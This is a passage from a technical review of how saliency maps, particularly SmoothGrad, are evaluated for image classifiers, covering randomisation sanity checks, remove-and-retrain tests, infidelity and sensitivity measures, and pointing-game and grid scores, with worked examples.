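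Adebayo and colleagues explain this by analysing a very simple network with one convolutional layer, which has a single 3 × 3 filter and is followed by a ReLU. The network's score is the sum of all the outputs. Each pixel away from the border feeds nine units. Only the units that are on pass back a gradient, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of those units' weights for that pixel.

Nine units can be on or off in 512 ways, so the map contains at most 512 different values away from the border, however many shades the photograph has. In a flat region the units are usually all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout that region. At an edge, some units switch, and the gradient changes.

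A single row of pixels is enough to show it. Suppose each unit multiplies the pixel to its left by 2, its own pixel by 1 and the pixel to its right by −2. These weights are arbitrary, and no training has taken place. The row is dark on the left and light on the right, and continues in the same way at both ends:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
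| Unit centred there | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.31 | 2.08 | 2.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The vanilla map is brightest around the edge when shown in absolute value. SmoothGrad keeps the edge because nearly every noisy copy has it. This filter misses edges that go from light to dark, but a real network has many filters that together respond to edges in all directions. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

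Averaging can even make an untrained network's map look better. Suppose the weights are 1, 0 and −1, which cancel out on a flat surface, and the photograph has faint grain with a standard deviation of 0.01. The grain then determines which units are on in the flat regions, so the vanilla gradient there jumps between −1, 0 and 1, and the edge is no brighter than this speckle. When SmoothGrad adds noise with σ = 0.1, each unit in a flat region is on in about half of the copies, and the contributions of neighbouring units nearly cancel. The expected gradient there is typically within about 0.07 of zero, while it is −0.5 or 0.5 at the four pixels around the edge. Averaging 50 copies leaves a sampling error of about 0.12, which is small enough for the untrained network's map to show a clear outline.

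Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. For three photographs, its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, since someone who already knows that the answer is "bird" may take the outline of a bird for the network's reason.

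This is a serious problem for judging coherence by eye. In a photograph of an animal against a clear sky, nearly all the edges belong to the animal, so an edge drawing highlights the right place. Smilkov and colleagues thought SmoothGrad helped most on such photographs. They could easily have checked for this by drawing SmoothGrad maps for an Inception v3 with random weights and mixing them in with the 200 they inspected. If many of those maps had also looked coherent, coherence would have been weak evidence of what the trained network had learned.

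Discriminativity still rules out a pure edge detector. A trained network may also rely on edges, in which case a map that traces them is correct.

### Shifting the input

A map can also change when the model's behaviour stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0. If a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, and every image becomes x + m, then changing the bias to b − w·m cancels the shift:

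w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All other weights stay the same, so the two networks give the same answer and have the same gradients for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore draw the same map for both.

The vanilla gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave the same maps after a constant shift to the pixel values, with the model adjusted so that its outputs stayed the same. The gradient multiplied by the input gave different maps, because the product includes the shifted pixel values. Integrated Gradients gave the same maps with a black baseline, which shifts along with the image, but not with a baseline fixed at zero.

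SmoothGrad passes or fails this test along with the method it averages. Adding noise to a shifted image gives the same result as shifting a noisy image, so if the underlying method produces the same maps with and without the shift, SmoothGrad does too. If those maps differ, averaging does not remove the difference. SmoothGrad therefore passed when applied to the vanilla gradient and failed when applied to the gradient multiplied by the input.

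The shift can differ from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the network's biases to compensate, so the network still gave exactly the same answers. The checkerboard nevertheless appeared in Integrated Gradients maps for a digit, even with a black baseline.

In practice, such a pattern could also affect SmoothGrad by changing the amount of noise. σ is fixed in the argument above, but Google's code sets it as a percentage of the range of the image's values. Adding a checkerboard with squares of 0 and 1 to a digit with values from 0 to 1 can double that range. At the 15% setting, σ would then rise from 0.15 to 0.30, and the map would change.

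The test only shows whether a method responds to a change that the network ignores. Guided Backpropagation passed it, yet produced the same map for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affects the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the map for a random network may highlight it, and a correct map for the trained network would highlight it too. The two maps then match even if the method depends on the weights.

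They designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet18 adapted to this task reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, the vanilla gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for this network. Both methods also highlighted the baboon for a random network and for one not yet adapted to the task.

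This shows that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights. That doesn't help someone looking at the map for an ordinary ImageNet photograph, where the method produced almost the same map with trained and random weights. Yona and Greenfeld tested only those two methods, not SmoothGrad, and judged the results by looking at example maps.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises a problem that matters more for SmoothGrad. Noisy maps have an advantage in these tests because the noise differs from one map to another. The paper proves that, if the shared pattern cannot be negative, a map of unrelated random values has the lowest expected SSIM, which the test counts as the best result.

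A calculation shows how much this could affect a comparison between the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad. Suppose a map consists of a stable pattern and static with equal variance, and the stable patterns before and after the weights are randomised have a correlation of 0.8. If the static in the two maps is unrelated, the whole maps have a correlation of only 0.4. Averaging 25 copies with independent static cuts the static's variance to a 25th and raises the correlation to 0.77. The smoothed map then looks much less sensitive to the weights, although the stable pattern depends on them as much as before.

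Their other objection is that some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is correct, because randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of smooth lake, no random layer on top can make the score depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both maps. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units connect to a new unit with random weights, and one group's activations are at least three times as strong as the other's. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's is larger at most about 10% of the time.

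Networks with shortcuts around their layers change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals because much of the signal bypassed that layer. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a map, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

Both sides have an interest in the result. Been Kim, who helped invent SmoothGrad, also worked on the 2018 tests. Binder and several co-authors helped develop LRP, which scores poorly on those tests. But the argument about noise rests on a proof that readers can check.

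A method can also pass the tests without being right. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and drew the resulting static would get a near-perfect score whenever the weights changed. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Researchers can also design a method to pass them. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) lets the gradients of all the classes compete for each pixel, and this change was enough for both LRP and the gradient multiplied by the input to pass. Its conclusion presents improvement in the maps themselves only as a possibility.

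### How much does a SmoothGrad map change?

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the advantage for noisy maps. In one version of the test, they averaged each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomised networks. They also randomised the lower layers first.

Applying this averaging to the vanilla gradient gives SmoothGrad, so the experiment directly compares the two. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two ImageNet classifiers, averaging strongly increased the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation, so SmoothGrad maps keep more of their appearance than vanilla maps when the weights become random. Guided Backpropagation's scores barely changed. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains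 only a small part of it.

Their second version compares the complexity of a method's maps before and after randomising the whole network. It sorts the values in a map into bins and computes the entropy, which is high if the values are spread evenly across the bins. A random network should produce a less informative map, with higher entropy. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. In some settings SmoothGrad even ranked slightly below a map of random values. Entropy doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so this ranking is only weak evidence of whether a map highlights the right ones.

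Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the original test and their two versions, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 across the networks and groups of methods they tried. The explanations from every method they tested, including SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree, so every method passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, a study of classifiers that identify crop diseases from photographs of leaves, provide numbers for SmoothGrad when the randomisation runs from the top down. They used 20 noisy copies with 10% noise and 40 photographs of apple leaves. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map:

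| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also the next four | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also the next four | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test, and that image structure determines much of its map regardless of what the classifier learned. The first two rows are weak evidence for this because most of the learned layers were still in place. The last row is stronger, since the correlation was still 0.26 when nothing learned remained in the network. Even that correlation may partly reflect the photographs, which show leaves on a plain background, because any two maps that are brighter on the leaf than around it will be correlated. The table also lacks a row for the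 vanilla gradient, so we can't tell from it what smoothing added.

Other papers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of a VGG16 and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) measures similarity after full randomisation and leaves out SSIM because of Binder's criticism.

The choice of measure is especially important for smooth maps with no negative values, such as SmoothGrad maps drawn in absolute values, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two of them. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between one method's maps before and after randomisation, but the brightest tenth of the maps overlapped by only 0.109, about as much as chance would give.

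This uncertainty applies even to the crop study's good-looking result. For the ordinarily trained classifier, the brightest SmoothGrad pixel fell on discoloured tissue in 62% of the photographs of diseased leaves, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. A farmer would probably find the SmoothGrad maps more convincing. But spots of disease differ sharply in colour and texture from the healthy leaf around them, and Saini and Manikandan point out that a method that used only the image would highlight them too.

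## Do smoothed maps find the pixels the model relies on?

The evidence is mixed, and the results depend on the smoothed map and the test. In one well-known experiment, deleting the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest did far less damage than deleting pixels at random, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did extremely well. SmoothGrad does better than the vanilla gradient on most tests of whether a map predicts how the network's score will change.

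### Deleting pixels and training again

The obvious way to check a map is to overwrite the pixels it marks as important with a fixed value, such as grey, and see how much worse the classifier does. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that the classifier may fail only because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues measured how serious this problem is. They overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the useful information, but the first network had not been trained on such images.

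Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network every time:

1. Use a trained network to compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, overwrite the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

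Lower accuracy indicates a better map, because the deleted pixels must have held information that the new network needed. Hooker and colleagues ran the test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), training five networks for each condition. Each smoothed map used 15 noisy copies of the image. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector.

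The table gives accuracy in per cent after they removed the top 90% of pixels:

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Vanilla gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

On Birdsnap, deleting the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the new network's accuracy by only 1.6 points, while deleting the same number at random lowered it by 28.5 points. Results were similar on ImageNet, where accuracy was 63.53% after random deletion, 65.94% with the edge filter, 66.75% with the vanilla gradient, 11.09% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% with VarGrad. Averaging helped Guided Backpropagation on Birdsnap, where accuracy after deletion fell from 59.76% to 47.71%, but the method still did worse than random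 deletion.

### The ranking kept the sign

A method whose ranking contains no information about which pixels matter should do about as well as random deletion. SmoothGrad did much worse, which suggests that its ranking was informative but put some of the important pixels last.

The likely reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, which put the most negative derivatives at the bottom. In the toy classifier that recognises a ball by its contrast with nine background pixels, a dark ball on a light background has a derivative of −10, and each background pixel has a derivative of about 1.1. A signed ranking puts the ball last, so removing the top 90% of pixels deletes the entire background and leaves the ball. Ranking by absolute value would delete the ball first.

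A second experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Hooker and colleagues also trained networks on images in which they kept only the highest-ranked pixels. Removing the top 90% is the same as keeping the bottom 10%, so the two experiments together show how useful each end of a ranking is. These are the accuracies on Birdsnap:

| Ranking | Only the top 10% kept | Only the bottom 10% kept |
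|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Vanilla gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 12.40 |

The top and bottom tenths of SmoothGrad's ranking are almost equally useful, and both are far more useful than a random tenth of the pixels. We would expect this if informative pixels have large derivatives of either sign. The vanilla gradient shows the same pattern more weakly, so averaging may have improved the map in a way that a signed ranking would not show.

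Smilkov and colleagues preferred absolute values for ImageNet photographs, so ROAR would test the maps they recommended only if it ranked pixels by the absolute value of the average. Hooker and colleagues describe no such test. In their closest experiment, they squared a single unaveraged map, which ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. The squared maps did slightly better than random, a much smaller gain than SmoothGrad-Squared's.

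We also can't infer much about the published average from the success of SmoothGrad-Squared, which came mostly from the variance in the gradient between noisy copies. VarGrad, which uses only that variance, did about as well. Hooker and colleagues point out that for many images the square of the average gradient is much smaller than the average squared gradient, so the two methods produce nearly the same map.

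### What a fall in accuracy measures

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. They left the reason for future work, but this difference could explain much of the result. Suppose an object fills a fifth of a 224 × 224 photograph, or about 10,000 pixels. Deleting the 90% of the photograph's pixels ranked highest by a compact map that covers the object removes all of them. Deleting 90% at random leaves about 1,000, roughly as many as in an entire CIFAR-10 image, and a new network can learn to recognise the object from those.

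The experiment with kept pixels fits this explanation. On ImageNet, keeping the top tenth of pixels according to SmoothGrad-Squared gave 63.25% accuracy, no better than the 63.60% for a random tenth, while the vanilla gradient's top tenth gave 67.63%. A compact patch is effective to delete but not especially useful to keep, because scattered pixels give a rough view of the whole scene. Hooker and colleagues consider this test much weaker because it separates the methods less clearly, but it shows that the methods' ranking can depend on whether researchers delete the bright pixels or everything else.

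ROAR also tests a new network, so a fall in accuracy shows that the deleted pixels held information about the class, but not that the original network used them. A program that ignores the classifier and outlines the most prominent object, like the one in the discussion of visual coherence, would probably do well on ROAR too. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls, the original network very likely did use those pixels. This is plausible for photographs of a single object, but it is the same kind of assumption as the one behind visual coherence.

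An artificial example in "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" shows how retraining the model can change the result of a deletion test. Each data point has 16 numbers, only four of which depend on the label. The other twelve were deleted first, as the worst possible ranking would have it. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all twelve were gone.

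Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as an error caused by testing without retraining. But all 16 numbers contain a shared random disturbance, and a least-squares model can use the twelve uninformative ones to cancel it. If one number is z + η, where z determines the label and η is the disturbance, and another number is just η, then their difference is z. A model that calculates this difference relies on both numbers, so deleting the second harms the model even though that number carries no information about the label on its own. A new model trained on only the four informative numbers can recover the lost performance by combining them differently to cancel the disturbance.

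Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) raise this objection in general form in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. A retrained network can use parts of the image that the original ignored, and its accuracy then doesn't show which pixels the original relied on. They add that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

Rong and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, examined this leak through the positions of the missing pixels, using the same maps as Hooker and colleagues. If a map outlines a heron perfectly, deleting the marked pixels leaves a grey silhouette of a heron, which the new network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, and the perfect map gets a bad result. Rong and colleagues found that the pattern of deleted pixels carried almost as much information about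 the class as the altered images did, and that filling the holes with the average colour barely hides the pattern. They conclude that this leak fundamentally affects many earlier evaluations, including ROAR.

Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, so that the network cannot easily detect where the holes were. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images.

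The leak can only raise the new network's accuracy, so it might explain part of SmoothGrad's 65.02%, along with the high accuracy at both ends of its ranking. It can't explain why accuracy fell to 12.40% for SmoothGrad-Squared, since the new network had the silhouettes there too. The leak therefore casts more doubt on Hooker's bad result for SmoothGrad than on the good results for the squared and variance maps.

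### Deleting pixels without retraining

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest keeping the original network and deleting the least important pixels instead of the most important. When they blackened the highest-ranked pixels for a VGG-16 network on ImageNet, several methods changed the output about as much as random deletion did, because scattered black pixels create false edges that disrupt the network. Deleting the lowest-ranked pixels partly avoids this problem, and should leave the output nearly unchanged if the map is good. However, this test measures how well a map identifies unimportant pixels, so a map could do well while ranking the important ones in the wrong order.

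In their study of noise as a filter, Mehrpanah and colleagues returned to the older method of deleting the most important pixels first without retraining, though they acknowledged its problems. On ImageNet, the deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.179 for SmoothGrad and 0.157 for SmoothGrad-Squared. Squaring also improved Integrated Gradients from 0.182 to 0.168. These gains are much smaller than those in ROAR. The noise level that their own rule selected gave 0.187, worse than the usual 10% noise.

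This comparison doesn't test the absolute value of the average either. Mehrpanah and colleagues reversed SmoothGrad's ranking to put the most negative averages first, because their formula for the averaged gradient begins with a minus sign. The computed average already includes that sign, so it doesn't justify the reversal. The reversed ranking would put a dark ball first but a light ball last.

### Does the map predict how the score changes?

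Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, take a different approach. They treat the map as a prediction and measure how wrong it is. If I is a change to the image and Φ is the map, then multiplying each pixel's change by its map value and adding up the results gives a predicted change in the score, I·Φ. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

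INFD = E[(I·Φ − (S(x) − S(x − I)))²]

For the score 4x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, the gradient (4, −0.5) predicts every change in the score exactly, so its infidelity is zero. If the first pixel changes by 0.1, a map with the values (3, 0) predicts a change of 0.3 instead of 0.4, which gives a squared error of 0.01.

The user has to choose which changes to average over, and this choice can determine which map has the lower infidelity. In the ripple example at x = 0, the smoothed gradient has the lower infidelity for a change of 0.1, but the vanilla gradient does for a change of 0.001.

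When the changes to the image are Gaussian noise with the same σ that SmoothGrad uses, no other map can have lower infidelity than the expected SmoothGrad map, because it is the best straight-line fit to the scores of the noisy copies. This test would confirm the mathematics of SmoothGrad but would provide no independent evidence that it finds the right pixels.

Yeh and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by changing the image in other ways. For maps used on their own, they replaced the image with a noisy version of a blank baseline. For maps multiplied by the image, they blanked out square patches.

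Their second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the image moves by at most a distance r:

SENS(x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

They estimated it from 50 random nearby images. A low value means a stable map, but not necessarily a useful one.

Smoothing might make maps more stable by making them less faithful. Yeh and colleagues proved two results about this. The first is that a smoothed map's max-sensitivity is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original maps around x. This holds if the noise has the same distribution around every image, because the difference between two averages can't exceed the average of the differences.

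The second result concerns infidelity and needs more assumptions. Take the map of a neighbouring image z, use it to predict the effect of I on the score at x, and call the mistake the error of z. The result depends on two ratios, each at its largest value over all images:

- C₁ is the average squared difference between the score's response to I at x and at its neighbours, divided by the neighbours' average squared error. It is small if the maps jump around much more than the score's behaviour does.
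- C₂ is the square of the neighbours' average error, divided by their average squared error. It is never more than 1, and it is small if the errors have different signs and cancel out.

The theorem then gives

INFD(smoothed map at x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD(original maps near x)

If C₁ is 0.04 and C₂ is 0.5, the smoothed map's infidelity is at most 83% of the average for the original maps. Smoothing can therefore reduce both measures at once if the gradient fluctuates while the score's response to larger changes stays steady. If that response varies from one neighbour to the next, C₁ is large and the theorem gives no guarantee.

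The paper gives the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, which can't be right because the bound is negative at C₁ = 0.5, and an average of squares can't be negative. The formula makes sense only for C₁ below ¼. The triangle inequality gives a slightly better version that replaces 1 − 2√C₁ with (1 − √C₁)² and holds for any C₁ below 1, so the error doesn't undermine the main conclusion.

Yeh and colleagues also describe a staircase-like function of two inputs, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. But raising b to 15.9 increases the function's value from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the increase of 2.

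### The measured effect on real networks

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues averaged 200 copies with uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction, not Gaussian noise. They scaled each map by the best constant before computing infidelity, so only the pattern of the map counted, not its overall size. The table shows averages over 50 images, and lower values are better in every column:

| Dataset and map | Sensitivity, vanilla | Sensitivity, SmoothGrad | Infidelity, vanilla | Infidelity, SmoothGrad |
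|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, map alone | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, times image | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, times image | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, times image | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

SmoothGrad more than halved infidelity for MNIST digits but hardly changed it for ImageNet photographs, where its main effect was to make the maps more stable. Yeh and colleagues' conclusion that it improved both measures for every method and dataset is therefore generous. For the photographs, the map they optimised for square patches reached an infidelity of 0.04.

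They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one classifier to rely on the image and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at the maps and guessed which half the classifier was using. They were right 47% of the time with the vanilla gradient and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than chance, although smoothing had reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. With a map optimised for removing one half or the other, they were right 88% of the time. Each percentage is based on only 32 answers, but 88% is far above chance. Smoothing improved the maps too little to help people tell which half the classifier used.

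A larger comparison comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, whose softened backward passes the paper calls Semantic Pullbacks. It includes the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad as baselines on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its infidelity test overwrites square patches with random values. It also reports faithfulness correlation, which compares the total map value inside a set of patches with the drop in the score when something covers them:

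| Network | Infidelity, vanilla | Infidelity, SmoothGrad | Correlation, vanilla | Correlation, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.3 | 66.9 | 0.241 | 0.331 |
| VGG | 100.1 | 52.0 | 0.457 | 0.513 |
| PVT (a transformer) | 8.9 | 8.8 | 0.105 | 0.096 |

Lower infidelity and higher correlation are better. SmoothGrad improved both measures on the two convolutional networks but barely improved them on the transformer. It reduced max-sensitivity on all three models.

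The correlation test uses the absolute values of the map, so it comes closer than ROAR to testing the pictures that Smilkov and colleagues preferred for photographs. On the convolutional networks, the smoothed map did better than the vanilla one, but the gains were moderate, and a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation in the score unexplained.

The same experiments show a better way to lower infidelity than averaging over noisy images. Softening the on/off switches inside ResNet-50 during the backward pass lowered infidelity to 6.0 in a single pass. Averaging these softened maps over noisy copies of the image raised it to 8.1, although averaging lowered it for the other two networks.

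### The gap between the smoothed score and the real one

The frequency-based study of grain that Mehrpanah and colleagues published in 2025 starts from the opposite assumption, that any departure from the original gradient is a loss of faithfulness. A smoothed map is the exact gradient of a surrogate, which for SmoothGrad is the blurred score. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradient of the original score and the gradient of the surrogate, added up over the training data. In symbols, with S̃ for the surrogate:

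G = ∫ ‖∇S(x) − ∇S̃(x)‖² dx

The vanilla gradient has no surrogate, so its gap is always zero. The gap therefore measures how much a method changes the gradient, but not whether the change is harmful. In the ripple example, the average squared difference between the gradients of the original and blurred scores is 12.5, even though the scores never differ by more than about 0.01.

Mehrpanah and colleagues used the change in a map's average spatial frequency (roughly, how fine its grain is) as a proxy for this gap, because for many explanation methods nobody can write down the surrogate needed to measure it directly. For a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered this frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. For a network trained with a softened ReLU, the gap was only 0.005, since there was less grain to remove. On ImageNet, they report SmoothGrad gaps of 0.017 for a ResNet-50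 and 0.001 for a vision transformer. Grad-CAM had much larger gaps on the same two networks, 0.130 and 0.041.

The substitute ignores where the bright pixels are, which is a serious weakness. Flipping a vanilla map from left to right leaves its average frequency unchanged, so the flipped map would have a gap of zero even though it highlighted the wrong side of the photograph. Integrated Gradients had a gap of only 0.007 on the Imagenette network, so its maps were about as grainy as the vanilla ones, but they may have highlighted different pixels.

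The results support training a smoother network if the goal is a smooth map, because this produces one without a gap between smoothness and faithfulness. Like training with noise, however, it does not explain an existing network.

### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the tests used different maps. The strong ROAR results come from the squared and variance maps, while the infidelity results come from the signed average. Infidelity can't fairly assess a squared map, which has no signs and so can't predict whether the score will rise or fall. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The signed average is often a better guide than the vanilla gradient to how the score responds to sizeable changes, while the squared maps are better at marking regions whose removal leaves a new network with little to learn from.

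The dark ball example shows that tests can give opposite results for the same map. As long as the ball stays darker than the background, the toy score is linear, so the gradient predicts every change and its infidelity is zero. Mild noise leaves the map almost unchanged, so the explanation gap is also close to zero. Yet the map gets the worst possible result on a signed deletion test, and the best possible result when the pixels are ranked by absolute value instead.

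Srinivas and Fleuret ran into the same problem with their own method, FullGrad, which combines the gradient with contributions from inside the network. Dropping the sign helped in deletion tests on photographs. But it hurt when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing the right strokes, because the map had to distinguish evidence for the 8 from evidence for the 3. They advise users to choose how to process a map according to the measure that matters for their application. This is sensible for someone with a definite task but riskier for someone comparing methods, because each method can then look best on the measure its inventors chose.

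The size of the change also matters. The explanation gap uses the gradient at the exact image as its reference, so it favours maps that describe tiny changes. Deletion and patch tests make large changes, for which the gradient at one point is often a poor guide. A doctor who wants to know whether a faint artefact in a scan could alter a diagnosis needs a map that is accurate for small changes, and SmoothGrad with 15% noise may hide the classifier's sensitivity to them. A smoothed map is more useful for judging whether the classifier would still recognise a bird with its head covered, although covering the head and rerunning the classifier would answer that question directly.

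## Can visual coherence and discriminativity be measured?

Visual coherence and discriminativity can both be scored, but a high score does not by itself show that a map is faithful. Since Smilkov and colleagues called for better metrics, other researchers have built tests of both qualities, though not all of these researchers tested SmoothGrad. Some have also trained classifiers on images with a planted clue, so that they know at least part of what a correct map should show.

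### Scoring a map against an outline

Suppose an image has ten pixels and the object covers the first four. The map's values are 6, 3, 1 and 0 on the object and 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the background. Three common scores are:

- The share of the map on the object. This is 10 out of a total of 16, or 62.5%. An evenly bright map would get 40%.
- Intersection over union. If we keep the four brightest pixels, two of them lie on the object. The kept pixels and the object together cover six pixels, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33.
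- The pointing game. The brightest pixel lies on the object, which counts as a hit. A method's score is its percentage of hits over many images.

If one of the background zeros becomes 7, the share falls to 10/23, or 43%, barely better than an evenly bright map. Intersection over union stays at 0.33, but the map now misses in the pointing game. Grainy maps are at a disadvantage in the pointing game because a single stray pixel can determine the result, so averaging could improve the score just by removing a few extreme values.

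Small choices in the evaluation rules also affect how methods compare. In 2026, *Playing the network backward* examined the pointing game in Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations. Quantus counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for brightest lies on the object. This favours LIME and KernelSHAP, which give one value to a whole patch of neighbouring pixels. If the brightest patch has 1,000 pixels and only 100 of them touch the object, Quantus records a hit, whereas a pixel drawn at random from the patch would hit the object 10% of the time. Drawing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of these two methods' advantage. Averaging every map over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels also brought the leading methods' scores closer together.

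*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) used the pointing game on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC and about 50,000 from COCO, two collections with labelled objects. Its new method produces black-and-white masks, which have no single brightest point. To get one, the researchers added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum, so the result depends partly on the blur.

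*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, which studies methods like SmoothGrad, checks whether the five brightest points fall inside a box around the object. Using five points makes the check less sensitive to a single stray pixel, but the box also contains some background, such as the grass between a gazelle's legs.

All these scores assume, as visual coherence does, that the classifier relies on the object. A faithful map of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would therefore still score poorly. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that such scores assume a classifier uses the same features as people do, which is often false.

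### Several photographs in a grid

Grid tests measure discriminativity without needing an outline. Researchers tile several photographs of different classes into one image, draw the map for one class, and measure how much of it falls in the right tile. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the score as

L = (sum of positive values in the right tile) / (sum of positive values in the whole grid)

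Suppose a 2 × 2 grid contains a cat, a car, a boat and a lamp, and the positive values in the "cat" map add up to 5, 2, 2 and 1 in those tiles. The score is the cat tile's share of the total, 5/10 or 0.5. An evenly bright map would score 0.25, and a perfect one would score 1. An edge detector that highlighted all four objects equally, whatever the class, would also score about 0.25, though it might score well on an outline test.

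The test uses only photographs that the network classifies confidently on their own, to make it unlikely that one tile contains evidence for another tile's class. In one grid with two breeds of dog, however, features of the dog in the lower right affected the score for the breed in the upper left. A map that highlighted both dogs would have lost points even though it might have been correct.

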